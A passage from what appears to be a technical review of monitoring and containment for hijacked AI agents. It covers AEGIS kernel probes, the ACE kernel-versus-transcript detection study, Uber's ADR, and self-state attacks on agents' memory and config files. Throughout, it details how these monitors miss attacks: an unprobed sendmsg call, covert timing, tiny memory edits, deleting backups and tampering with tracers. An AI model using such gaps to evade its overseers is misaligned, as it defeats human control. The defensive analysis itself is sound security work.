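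The experimenters then compared AEGIS with simpler defences on the same four attacks. A data-leak scanner, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each detected or blocked two, and a tool that analysed each agent's behaviour in isolation detected none. The comparison favours AEGIS because it counts detecting an attack as equal to blocking it. An operator would probably prefer the sandbox for the two attacks it blocks, since AEGIS reports a violation only after it has happened. There is a reasonable case for running both, because the sandbox missed the other two attacks.

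### What one reporting interval exposes

Estimating the possible loss requires the speed of the network, not the size of a test payload. Li and colleagues do not name their cluster, but three of the four researchers work at Texas Tech University, which runs a cluster whose nodes match the test server in processor model, core count and memory. ACCESS's catalogue entry for that cluster, *Texas Tech REPACSS CPU*, lists an Ethernet connection of 25 gigabits per second for each node, which is 3.125 GB per second at full speed.

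| Reporting interval | Median detection delay | Verifier's processor use | Most data the link can carry in one interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.439% | 0.31 GB |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.039% | 3.1 GB |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% | 31 GB |

At the default interval, the link can carry about six million times the largest amount that left in the tests. An attacker would probably move less data out of the building, because the university's internet connection and the model provider may both be slower than the node's own link. Data could move faster inside the cluster. According to ACCESS, each node also has two InfiniBand cards, which are high-speed network cards that run at 200 gigabits per second each. If the storage were fast enough, a hijacked agent could use them to copy up to 50 GB in a second to a folder that another agent reads.

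A shorter interval reduces the exposure in proportion and raises the verifier's processor use by about the same factor. Processor use stays below half a percent even at an interval of a tenth of a second, so a site that handles valuable data has little reason to accept an interval of ten seconds. But no practical interval protects a small secret, because the 50 bytes that leaked in the smallest test are enough to hold a password.

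The reporting interval also determines how soon anyone notices that a node has stopped reporting. Spina and colleagues recommend treating a node as failed once it has been silent for twice that interval. At the default setting, a node that stopped reporting could keep sending data for two seconds, up to 6.25 GB, before it was treated as failed.

### The missing measurement of containment

The damage formula also needs the containment time c. Li and colleagues say that the response window depends on the containment path as well as the interval, but they report no measured time for any of the four responses. Their results therefore give an estimate of T but not of T + c.

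Slurm's documentation suggests that c could be much larger than T. According to SchedMD's *scancel* manual page, in an ordinary cancellation Slurm sends the program a signal to finish, waits for a period that the site configures, then sends a signal that forces it to stop. The wait gives programs time to clean up, but a hostile program can ignore the first signal and keep sending data until it is forced to stop. If AEGIS uses ordinary cancellation and the site has set a wait of 30 seconds, T + c is about 31 seconds, and a node could send 97 GB in that time.

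AEGIS could avoid the wait by sending the forcing signal at once, and suspending the job first might also be faster. Even the forcing signal does not always end a process promptly. In a 2022 SchedMD support ticket, *Job not ending with signals*, the log shows that Slurm gave up on the job a minute after that signal. The company's engineer explains that this typically happens when a process is waiting on a faulty network filesystem. Such a process is unlikely to be sending data, but the delay is another reason to measure containment on the cluster that will use it.

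### Budgets checked afterwards and budgets enforced inline

AEGIS profiles can include a budget for outgoing data, but it does not work as the cap C in the damage formula because AEGIS attaches its probes to tracepoints. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) explains that tracepoints can observe a system call but cannot block it. Linux also has security hooks that run before a sensitive operation completes, and an eBPF program attached to one of them can refuse the operation.

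Let B be the budget, and let T now run from the moment the agent exceeds it. The agent can send the whole of B without breaking a rule. It can then continue at full speed until the next report reaches the verifier and Slurm stops the job. With a check after the fact, the bound is

loss ≤ B + r × (T + c)

An inline check compares the size of each transfer with the remaining allowance before the data leaves, and refuses the transfer if it is too large. Then the bound is

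loss ≤ B

With a budget of 10 MB, the 25-gigabit link, a T of one second and containment assumed to be instantaneous, checking afterwards allows up to 3,135 MB to leave, while checking inline allows up to 10 MB. Lowering the budget to 1 MB reduces the inline bound by 90% but the bound for checking afterwards by only 0.3%, because nearly all of the possible loss in that case occurs during the delay.

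Either kind of budget works only if the system counts the data leaving by every route. The AEGIS probes cover two calls that can send data over a network, *write* and *sendto*, but Li and colleagues list no probe for *sendmsg*, which also sends data. A program that uses *sendmsg* may be able to send data without adding to the total. The probe for new connections would still record the destination, but that does not help if the data goes to the approved model provider.

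*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is an example of inline enforcement. A person marks each sensitive file as allowed, denied or "no egress". An agent may read a no-egress file, but the kernel then blocks it from using the network. The mark spreads to any process the agent starts and any ordinary file it writes, and any other process that reads one of those files also loses network access. Cui and colleagues tested 19 security properties 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. In one test, a program opened its connection before reading the protected file, and the kernel still blocked the data it tried to send afterwards.

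Against cooperating agents, ContractWarden's no-egress mark has an advantage over the covert-channel alert in AEGIS. An attacker can avoid the alert by waiting until the AEGIS time window has passed before the second agent reads the file, but waiting does not remove the mark. However, ContractWarden keeps its marks in the kernel of one machine, so an agent on a different node could read the same shared file without inheriting the restriction. The central verifier in AEGIS receives reports from both nodes.

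ContractWarden also slowed file-heavy benchmarks by 12% to 13% in a virtual machine and by 36% to 62% on a physical one. It cannot permit selected destinations once a process has read a marked file. The agents AEGIS is meant to protect rely on an outside model provider, so they would lose contact with their model at that point. Neither system offers the inline budget these agents need for the connection to the provider. Li and colleagues accept that some resources may need stronger inline enforcement than AEGIS provides.

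### Harm that AEGIS would not report

Even with instant containment, AEGIS could act only on violations of the profile. Li and colleagues state that the guarantee is only as strong as that profile, and that high-assurance sites still need people to review it. Review is difficult because an overly broad permission causes no trouble in normal use, while a rule that is too strict interrupts somebody's work and is more likely to be reported.

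Even a well-written profile lets through harmful actions that are on the list. The genome agent, for instance, could include patient records in the text it sends to its model provider. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, calls this a semantic gap. A kernel probe records that a program connected or wrote data, but not that it sent an email or queried a database. The specification therefore treats kernel monitoring as a backstop to checks with access to an action's meaning.

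Leaks within the budget cause no violation either. Because AEGIS ties each profile to a single job, an agent that runs every night may be able to leak B every night.

AEGIS also depends on a complete record of what the agent does. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a related scheme that certifies agents' actions, gives this assumption a separate error term in its guarantee. It also shows that the assumption can be satisfied by giving credentials only to the component that carries out the actions, because the agent then cannot act by any other route. On the clusters that AEGIS protects, however, agents hold their users' credentials. A hijacked agent could use a login key to start work on a machine that has no collector, and AEGIS would record only the connection.

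Li and colleagues assume that attackers do not control the kernel, the collector or the scheduler. The assumption about the kernel is the most serious. If a hijacked agent exploited a kernel flaw, it could feed false events to the collector, which would sign them as usual. Without detection or an inline cap, the loss would have no limit. Containment would also be unreliable, because Slurm stops a job by sending instructions to a program on the same compromised node. Revoking the agent's credentials from another machine could still limit further damage, but the verifier would first need some sign that the node's reports were false.

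## What kernel traces detect that agent transcripts miss

The kernel probes in AEGIS record that a program read a file or sent data, but not why. An agent's transcript, which contains the user's request, the agent's messages and its tool calls, shows the reasons for an action but covers only what passes between the agent and its tools. If an attacker has altered a tool so that it also copies a password, the tool can still return the expected result, and the transcript will look normal.

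*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much kernel traces and agent transcripts each help a detector. It compares ten detectors on Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), a corpus built for the study that contains both kinds of record for 4,047 agent sessions. ACE covers 17 threat models, compared with the four attacks used to test AEGIS, and some of its tests use kinds of attack that were missing from the detectors' training data.

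### Two kinds of evidence from one session

Each session ran in a new container with one agent and one task. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, with the model Claude Haiku 4.5. King and colleagues kept three records of each session:

- **The system-call trace.** The Linux tool strace recorded 15 kinds of system call, made by the agent or by any program it started. A session produced about 3,500 entries on average.
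- **The tool manifest.** Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and outside services. An MCP server sends the agent a manifest with the name, description and expected inputs of each tool. The experimenters saved it once, before the agent started.
- **The transcript.** This includes the prompt, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results.

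The trace is the kernel evidence, and the manifest and transcript together are the application evidence. Comparing them is fair only if each trace belongs to the right session. The experimenters tested this by running 30 sessions, three at a time, with a different tag in each session's commands and file names. None of the 8,240 recorded events carried another session's tag.

Most of the threat models pair a way of reaching the agent with a harmful action, such as a web page that makes the agent run a command. The attacks arrived through files, web pages, retrieved documents, the user's own prompt, the agent's memory files and tampered versions of 31 real MCP servers. King and colleagues grouped the attacks into 12 "attack mechanics" by what a sensor could observe. Running a hidden command is the same mechanic whether the instruction came from a file or a web page.

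A planted attack does not always succeed, so nearly every attack came with a rule for recognising its effect. One rule matches when a program opens a credentials file and then sends data to the attacker's address. The rules matched in 1,358 sessions, which count as attacks. Another 1,225 sessions had no planted attack. In 1,002 "dormant" sessions, the attack was present but the agent never used the poisoned item. A further 66 sessions had attacks that leave no sign in either record. The main results count both of these groups as harmless. The experimenters left out the remaining 396 sessions, in which the agent used the poisoned item but the rule did not match.

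### Turning the records into features

Four of the ten detectors take numbers as input, so the experimenters reduced each session to 57 kernel features and 29 application features. Of the kernel features, 42 describe 14 kinds of system call, with three numbers for each: the count, its logarithm and its share of all calls. Three give totals for the session. Eight relate one kind of call to another, for instance to reveal a program that writes files and then deletes them. The last four count distinct network addresses and file paths.

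The application features include 4 on prompt shape, 10 on the manifest, 13 on tool calls and their results, and 2 on text that first appears in a result. Typical examples are the length of the longest tool description and the proportion of calls that ended in an error. None of the 86 features contains a file name or an address, so an attacker cannot evade them by renaming things.

The other six detectors are language models. They receive the original manifest and transcript as application evidence, and a short summary of the kernel evidence with the count of each call, plus the actual network addresses and the names of temporary files.

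### What AUROC measures

A detector gives each session a score, and a higher score means more suspicion. The usual way to compare detectors is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of the attack and s₋ the score of the harmless session. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless sessions score 0.5 and 0.2. The attack has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

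The ten detectors belong to four families, and the table shows one from each: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees; TabPFN, a model pretrained on tables of data; Qwen3-80B, a general language model given instructions and 14 labelled examples; and Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model fine-tuned on ACE.

| Detector | Attack types | Application only | Kernel only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
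| XGBoost | Known | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| | Held out | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | Known | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.986 |
| | Held out | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B | Known | 0.676 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| | Held out | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Known | 0.925 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
| | Held out | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

In the "known" rows, the detector had been trained on other examples of the same mechanics. For the "held out" rows, King and colleagues sorted the mechanics into seven families, trained each detector on six and tested it on the seventh, repeating this until each family had been held out. Operators should rely on the held-out figures, because real attackers may use techniques that are not in the training set.

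Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best result for all ten detectors on known attacks and for seven of the ten on held-out families. On the held-out families, adding kernel evidence to application evidence helped all ten detectors, and the 95% interval for each difference, estimated by resampling, excluded zero. Adding application evidence to kernel evidence clearly helped four, clearly hurt Llama, and made no clear difference to the other five. So there is a strong case for adding kernel traces to a monitor that reads only transcripts, and a weaker one for the reverse.

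Counts of system calls were more useful than the calls themselves. Four models that read the raw stream of calls scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on held-out families, close to guessing. A fifth model, which read the counts instead, scored 0.84.

### How far the kernel result can be trusted

Llama's score of 0.922 is the highest in the held-out tests, but much of it depends on names. When the experimenters replaced most addresses and temporary file names with placeholders, in both training and testing, the score fell to 0.759, about what XGBoost achieves from counts alone. Some of the removed information was probably legitimate evidence, since knowing where data went is useful to any investigator. But Llama may also have learned names that the test attacks had in common, and a real attacker would choose different ones.

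The way sessions were labelled could also favour detectors that read the kernel trace. A session counts as an attack only if a rule matched the recorded evidence, and for 70 of the 141 attack designs the rule used only the kernel trace. King and colleagues tested for this bias by keeping only the 239 attack sessions whose main effect was visible in the application evidence. Kernel evidence still beat application evidence on held-out families for the fine-tuned language models and the models pretrained on tables, so the advantage does not come only from the labelling. The test did not resolve the question for every detector.

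The test with a different agent used 592 new sessions from Mistral's Devstral 2 model, running in a small program written for the test. The detectors were trained on ACE sessions with the same family of attack, so only the agent was new. With the combined evidence, XGBoost averaged 0.842 and Qwen 0.998 over five attack families. Llama averaged 0.849 with kernel evidence alone, but its scores ranged from 0.605 on credential theft to 1.000 on command injection.

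TabPFN's score dropped to 0.662, and the experimenters traced the failure to one feature, the number of paths used in the temporary directory. Claude Code writes there in every session, while the new agent wrote nothing there in 57% of its sessions. An ordinary software update could change an agent's behaviour in the same way, so an operator would need to retest a trained detector after each update.

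### Attacks that only one kind of evidence reveals

The averages hide large differences between mechanics. King and colleagues treat an AUROC of 0.75 as the minimum for acceptable detection. Each kind of evidence reached that level alone on seven of the 12 mechanics. The table gives results on known attack types for the other five, averaged over the ten detectors.

| Attack mechanic | Application only | Kernel only | Both |
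|---|---|---|---|
| Silent theft through a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Audit-log poisoning | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Tampering with a tool's declared format | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| Injection through a retrieved reference | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

Silent theft through a log is the clearest case for kernel traces. A tool reads a credential and writes it to a log while doing its normal job, and neither step appears in the transcript. An attack through a retrieved reference shows the opposite pattern, because it changes only text and causes no unusual system calls. Preference manipulation was the only attack mechanic that needed both kinds of evidence to reach 0.75. The audit-log result is the least certain of the five, since it depends on only 11 attack sessions.

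King and colleagues list three kinds of attack that leave no sign in either the kernel trace or the agent transcript: false content in a tool's result, signals hidden in the timing of calls, and messages hidden in blank spaces. False content is the most worrying for an operator. An agent that pays an invoice using an altered account number makes the same system calls as one that pays the right supplier.

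### Dormant attacks and quiet ones

To check how much their results depend on which sessions count as attacks, the experimenters also rescored the seven trained detectors, counting both the dormant sessions and the ambiguous ones left out earlier as attacks. AUROC fell by between 0.081 and 0.179, to between 0.496 and 0.787. Adding only the ambiguous sessions, in which the agent did use the poisoned item, changed AUROC by no more than 0.045.

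The detectors therefore respond mainly to what an attack does and would give an operator little warning of a tampered tool before the agent used it. Attestation is better suited to detecting a poisoned program in advance, but neither method would reliably reveal a poisoned web page beforehand.

Quiet attacks may be difficult to detect as well. The median harmless session and the median attack session each started seven programs. At the 99th percentile, harmless sessions started 63 and attack sessions 23,453. Most of the difference between the two groups is in such extremes, and some attacks in the corpus were designed to exhaust the machine's resources. An attacker who kept every count within the normal range might score much lower. The researchers wrote the attacks by hand and did not adapt them to evade the detectors, so ACE does not estimate how much lower.

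### Limits of the experiment

The detectors in ACE score a session after it has ended, so the detection delay T in the damage formula includes the rest of the session. Half of the ACE sessions finished within 8.8 seconds, but many agents work for hours. At the 20 MB per second of the earlier example, an agent could send 176 MB in 8.8 seconds.

Because ACE scores sessions separately, it also does not test attacks split across several runs. The main corpus has only one agent model, and all its network traffic went to a stand-in server, so an attacker's connection always succeeded. The experimenters saved the manifest only once, so that record would not show whether a server changed its tool descriptions during the session.

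All the results depend on the sensor working. strace ran inside the agent's container, which had permission to trace processes, and a hijacked agent could use the same permission to interfere with strace. The trace would record an attempt, but the detectors do not use that entry. King and colleagues also exclude attacks that escape the container. AEGIS makes a similar assumption about its collector, so neither system provides evidence about an attacker who controls the machine doing the recording.

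### Why a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high

AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors, but an operator cannot use it to predict how many alerts will be wrong. About 37% of the scored sessions in ACE are attacks, and the share should be far smaller in a normal company.

Take a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If nearly all sessions are harmless, it raises about 100 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, analysts would spend 25 hours a day clearing them. The share of alerts that are real follows from

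real share = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the proportion of sessions that are attacks, R the proportion of attacks that the detector catches, and F the false-alarm rate. On the ACE sessions with MCP servers, XGBoost caught 86.2% of attacks when the experimenters allowed at most 1% false alarms. The table uses that figure for R and 1% for F.

| Attacks per 10,000 sessions | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
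|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 (as in ACE) | 3,189 | 63 | 98% |
| 100 | 86 | 99 | 47% |
| 10 | 8.6 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

With ten attacks a day, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.09% for half the alerts to be real. The operator could lower it by raising the alert threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks. The 86.2% detection rate is also optimistic, because it applies to known attack types and the experimenters chose the threshold using the same sessions they used to measure the rate.

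Qwen's results show how misleading a good AUROC can be here. On the sessions with MCP servers, Qwen caught 73% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. When the false-alarm rate was capped at 1%, it caught only 0.7%, because it had given many sessions the same score and no threshold could separate them. A company with 10,000 sessions a day would have to choose between about 730 false alarms a day and missing almost every attack.

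Fixed rules can do even worse. Falco is a widely used open-source program that checks system calls against rules for suspicious behaviour. King and colleagues applied the default Falco rules that their traces could support, and at least one rule fired in every session, harmless or not. The rules flag programs that start a shell, read certain system files or create hidden files, all of which Claude Code does in normal work.

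A developer of agent monitors described a similar failure in August 2026. Agents in a real incident had passed commands through datasets they wrote themselves, so he added a rule that blocked any computing step that used a file created in the same session. The rule also blocked every ordinary data pipeline he tried, because pipelines save intermediate results and read them back. This is one person's test of his own software, and nobody appears to have repeated it, but the reason for the failure would apply to any rule based only on where a file came from.

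### ADR: monitoring agents across a company

Uber runs a system called Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR) on its employees' laptops. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *ADR* that it had been running for over ten months, had reached more than 7,200 machines and was processing over 10,000 agent sessions a day.

ADR uses only application evidence. Once an hour, a program on each laptop reads the logs of coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code and reconstructs the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. A language model then screens every session. If it finds anything suspicious, a second model investigates, with access to the tools' source code, descriptions of known attacks and the company's policies.

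The developers tested ADR on a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. It caught 28 of the 42 (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three competing detectors each caught 8 to 17 attacks and wrongly flagged 30 to 40 harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, ADR caught all 38 attacks but wrongly flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks.

No false alarms in 260 tasks is a good result, but if the tasks were a random sample of normal work, the true rate could still be as high as 1.15%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would produce about 115 false alarms a day, so the benchmark is too small to rule out the problem in the example above.

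ADR caught all nine attacks that aimed to bypass security controls or disrupt operations, but only one of five that abused permissions the agent already had. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but this was ADR's worst category, and abuse of valid permissions is what makes a hijacked agent hard to recognise.

Cheap screening caused some of the misses. When the developers sent every task directly to the second model, detection rose to about 80%, the cost per task increased from 2.4 to 3.1 cents, and two false alarms appeared. If production sessions behaved like the benchmark tasks, Uber would pay about $70 more a day, and its analysts would have to clear about 77 more false alarms a day. The extra money is trivial for a large company, so the main constraint is the analysts' time.

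In daily use, 49% of the alerts that reached analysts were false alarms, 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers, and 34% were real problems. Li, Hu and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to complicated sessions that the system passed on as a precaution. They don't report the total number of alerts, and nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed, so the 67% applies only to the benchmark.

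Nobody has tested whether kernel traces would improve ADR. The capture method in ACE needs a container around each session and does not cover agents built into code editors or desktop applications. Many of the agents on Uber's laptops are built into such programs.

ADR also reads the logs only once an hour, which limits what it can prevent. An agent sending 20 MB per second could send 72 GB between readings. Exposed credentials were the most common real problem, and these had often already left the company by the time ADR reported them, so Uber could only replace them.

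Uber therefore added a check that runs before the coding tool sends a prompt to the model. It searches the text for patterns typical of passwords and keys and can block the prompt. Of 212 strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. Precision does not measure how many credentials the check missed. The check also examines only prompts, so it would not stop a hijacked agent from sending a key out through a shell command.

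## How far operating-system controls protect a self-hosted agent

Kernel traces and transcripts record what an agent does during a session, but a compromise can outlast the session. A self-hosted agent, which runs on its user's machine, keeps notes and settings in ordinary files and reads them when it next starts. If an instruction injected through a web page makes the agent add a false line to one of those files, the agent may still act on that line weeks later, long after the page is gone.

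Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, call this a self-state attack. They test how far the operating system can prevent such attacks, detect them and repair the damage. They published the study in July 2026 and later revised it, with new experiments and more cautious conclusions. They take the hijacking of the agent as given and trust the kernel. The files at risk belong to three layers:

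- **Instruction files** describe the agent's persona, its rules and its tools.
- **Memory files** hold long-term notes and daily logs.
- **Configuration files** contain service addresses, safety thresholds, credentials and a list of recurring tasks.

### Why the kernel sees only ordinary writes

An operating system normally protects a file by refusing access to programs that don't need it. This stops a hijacked agent from deleting the user's photographs, but the agent has to update its own memory to be useful. A malicious update comes from the same process and user account as a legitimate one and changes the same file through the same system call. Chen and colleagues write this as A(R) ⊆ L(R). For a state file R, every operation in the attacker's set A(R) is also in L(R), the set of operations the agent legitimately performs.

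A file monitor records which file changed, the kind of operation, the change in size, any change in permissions, and the time since the previous operation on that file. It might record that the agent added 63 bytes to its memory, but the record would be the same whether those bytes were a customer's new address or a false account number.

The July version concludes that no permission system can block these attacks without also blocking normal behaviour. The revised *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) limits the claim to policies that judge an operation by these features alone. An operator could give the policy more information. For example, the agent might have to submit each memory update to a separate program, which alone would have permission to write to memory and could take the agent's current task into account. Neither version tests such a design.

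### The 23 types of attack

Chen and colleagues classify the attacks along four axes, each matching something the kernel can record.

| Axis | Options | What the kernel records |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Memory, instruction or configuration files | File path |
| Mechanism | Modify, add, delete, or deny access by changing permissions | Kind of operation |
| Granularity | Whole file, tens to hundreds of bytes, about a line, or at most four bytes | Change in size |
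| Timing | A single event, during a busy period, during a quiet one, or spread over many small edits | Time since the previous operation |

Blocking an agent from reading its rules can do as much harm as changing them, because the agent may then carry on with default settings.

Leaving timing aside, the axes give 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 combinations. The researchers kept 23 and dropped the rest as meaningless or redundant. A change of permissions, for instance, has no size, so it counts once per target. Nine of the 23 types affect memory, nine affect instructions and five affect configuration. Applying them to particular files gives 43 operations, such as deleting the long-term memory file or changing a few bytes of a setting.

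To obtain realistic background activity, the researchers ran a simplified version of OpenClaw with the model Gemini 3 Flash. The agent worked through 30 tasks in each of four workloads, in five different orders. Its state files recorded 1,677 events in the operations workload, which involves changing the agent's own settings, compared with 98 in general assistance, 42 in research and 29 in coding. In the July version, the researchers tested access controls and detectors on these traces, inserting attack events for the detection tests.

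### Locking the files

The July version simulates increasingly strict locks. Each row below adds files to those already locked. The last four columns show the percentage of its legitimate events that each workload could still carry out.

| Read-only files | Attack types blocked | Coding | Research | Operations | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Persona files | 9% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
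| + other instruction files | 39% | 100 | 100 | 61 | 92 |
| + configuration files | 61% | 100 | 100 | 11 | 69 |
| + long-term memory | 70% | 93 | 90 | 9 | 31 |
| + daily logs | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Locking an agent's instruction and configuration files blocks 14 of the 23 attack types. Coding and research agents lose nothing from this, but the operations agent could make only 11% of its normal changes. Chen and colleagues recommend this level of protection in general, though they accept that the right level depends on whether an agent has to change its configuration while it runs.

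In the simulation, a read-only file cannot change, but in practice it sometimes can. The revised version tests real locks on the long-term memory file by trying to alter it in six ways.

| Lock | Operations blocked | Operations still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file owned by the agent | Overwrite, append, truncate | Replace, delete, restore write permission and then overwrite |
| Read-only file owned by the administrator | Overwrite, append, truncate, restore write permission and then overwrite | Replace, delete |
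| Immutable flag, AppArmor or Landlock | All six | None |

Ordinary read-only permission protects a file's contents, but on Linux the right to delete or replace a file comes from its folder. File permissions alone would therefore block fewer attacks than the simulation suggests. The immutable flag forbids any change to a file, while AppArmor and Landlock restrict what a program may do. All three stopped every operation in the test, but they also blocked an update the operator had approved. For the one file tested, none of the five locks gave full protection while allowing normal updates.

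### Detection tuned to the workload

Operators have to rely on detection for files that must stay writable. A file-integrity monitor, which compares each file with a stored hash, caught every attack in the July experiments. It also flagged between 76% and 99% of legitimate changes, depending on the workload.

Chen and colleagues therefore built a detector that learns what is normal for each workload. For every file and kind of operation, it calculates the usual change in size and the usual time between changes. It then scores each new event:

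score = max(|δ − μₛ| / σₛ, |log Δt − μₜ| / σₜ)

Here δ is the change in size and Δt the time since the previous change of the same kind. The means μₛ and μₜ and the standard deviations σₛ and σₜ come from normal activity, with time on a logarithmic scale. A score of 2 or more raises an alarm. Suppose additions to a daily log average 200 bytes, with a standard deviation of 80. A malicious addition of 600 bytes scores 5 and raises an alarm, but one of 100 bytes scores 1.25 and passes if its timing is also normal. Any operation the detector has never seen on that file raises an alarm automatically.

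The next table groups the attack types by the detector's lowest detection rate in any of the four workloads.

| Files | At least 80% | 50% to 79% | Below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Configuration | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Memory | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Detection worked best on instruction files, because agents rarely write to them, so almost any change stands out. The main exception was the user-profile file, which the general assistant often edits. Small edits to configuration files were easy to detect in the coding and research workloads, but the detector caught only 53% to 68% of them in the other two. Among attacks on memory files, it reliably caught only those that replaced or deleted a whole file.

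The detector wrongly flagged 8% of legitimate events in the operations workload, 18% in general assistance, 33% in research and 36% in coding. The coding figure is very uncertain because each trial had only about ten legitimate events.

The number of false alarms depends on how many events occur as well as on the false-alarm rate. The coding agent's state files recorded about one event every five tasks, so a 36% rate amounts to one false alarm in about 14 tasks. The operations agent's files recorded about 11 events per task, so even an 8% rate amounts to nearly one false alarm per task. An operations agent therefore needs a much lower rate to keep the number of alarms manageable.

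### Attacks that resemble normal updates

All four attack types with a detection rate below 50% make small changes to memory. In the workload where each type was hardest to detect, the detector flagged 42% of line-sized edits, 37% of line-sized additions, 27% of edits of at most four bytes and 23% of additions of at most four bytes. Four bytes are enough to change a digit or turn "yes" into "no". The attacker does not have to word the change cleverly, because the detector does not read the text.

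Chen and colleagues call these attacks indistinguishable at the operating-system level, which slightly overstates their results. In the operations workload, the detector flagged 27% to 42% of three of these attack types but only 8% of legitimate events, so it could tell them apart to some extent. Its performance was close to chance only for the tiny additions in the general workload, where it flagged 23% of attacks and 18% of legitimate events. Even so, an operator cannot depend on a detector that misses more than half of the attacks.

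Good timing helped the attacker in a few cases. Detection of large memory edits fell from 77% to 47% when they coincided with a busy period in the operations workload, but choosing a busy or quiet moment moved only two of the 23 attack types into a different detection group. The tests did not include an attack spread over many small edits. Each edit would look normal by itself, so a detector that scores one event at a time would probably miss the attack.

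The revised version replaces the inserted events with 55 attack runs. In 35 of them, the model followed planted text and changed a state file. In the other 20, the experimenters carried out the operation directly under the agent's account. They also recorded 60 normal runs, and the agent legitimately changed its state files in 32 of those. The table gives results for five of the nine detectors.

| Detector | Attack runs caught | Normal runs flagged |
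|---|---|---|
| AIDE (any change to a state file) | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco (rules written for state files) | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE (unfamiliar sequences of system calls) | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Workload-tuned detector | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART (a trained decision tree) | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged exactly the 32 normal runs in which the agent changed a state file, so it detects file changes rather than attacks. The workload-tuned detector was more selective, but it could score only 23 of the attack runs because it needs a write of known size. Used alone, it would have caught 20 of the 55 attacks, or 36%.

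The evidence for tuning the detector to each workload is also weak. A version trained on all four workloads together caught 19 of the 23 attacks and flagged 10 normal runs. This differs from the results with per-workload tuning by one attack and three false alarms, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The kernel's records were more useful for investigating. In all 21 runs where an attack had changed a state file, they showed which file had changed and which agent process was responsible. They did the same in 21 matched harmless runs. An investigator can therefore find out which process changed which file, but needs other evidence to decide whether the change was malicious.

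### What a backup limits

If an attack gets through, the operator can restore an earlier copy of the files. In the July version, the researchers took snapshots after every 5, 15, 30 or 60 events and simulated 640 recoveries from eight attacks. Assuming the corruption had been detected, restoring removed it every time. In another 80 cases, the attack also deleted the backups and recovery always failed. In the revised version, backups survived this kind of attack in storage that the agent could not alter, but not under the agent's own account.

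The backup interval limits how much legitimate work a restore discards. The operations agent lost an average of 4 events with a snapshot every 5 events, and 35 with a snapshot every 60. Those figures apply only if the operator knows when the corruption began, because a recent snapshot may already contain it.

Let I be the time between snapshots, and let T and c be the detection delay and containment time from the damage formula, with c running until the restore. The last clean snapshot can be up to I older than the corruption, so

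work lost ≤ I + T + c

If the operator takes daily snapshots and a false memory goes unnoticed for ten days, restoring a clean snapshot may discard 11 days of work. If the operator keeps only a week of snapshots, all of them contain the false memory. More frequent snapshots reduce the loss when detection is fast, but when detection is slow, the operator also needs to keep old snapshots longer. The small memory edits that the detector tends to miss may go unnoticed indefinitely, in which case backups don't limit the loss either.

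A backup also does not limit what the agent does while its files are corrupted. An agent with a false account number in its memory may pay the wrong supplier, and restoring the memory file does not return the money, recall a sent email or make a stolen key secret again. The key's owner can revoke it, but only after discovering the theft. Neither version of the study measures harm outside the machine, so the perfect recovery rate they report applies only to the files.

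Even on the machine, restoring one file may not be enough. Text that the agent has already read stays in the running model's context, so the agent could write it back after the restore. The agent may also have copied a false memory into its instructions. A careful operator would end the session and check the other state files before restarting the agent.

### Checks inside the agent

Backups and locks work only if the agent cannot get around them. Chen and colleagues assume that the defences run under a separate account, but two audits of existing agent software found important checks inside the agent itself.

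*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four agent runtimes, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Each was the most popular project on GitHub in its design group. OpenClaw offers many features, IronClaw is designed mainly for security, Nanobot has a small codebase, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a restricted environment.

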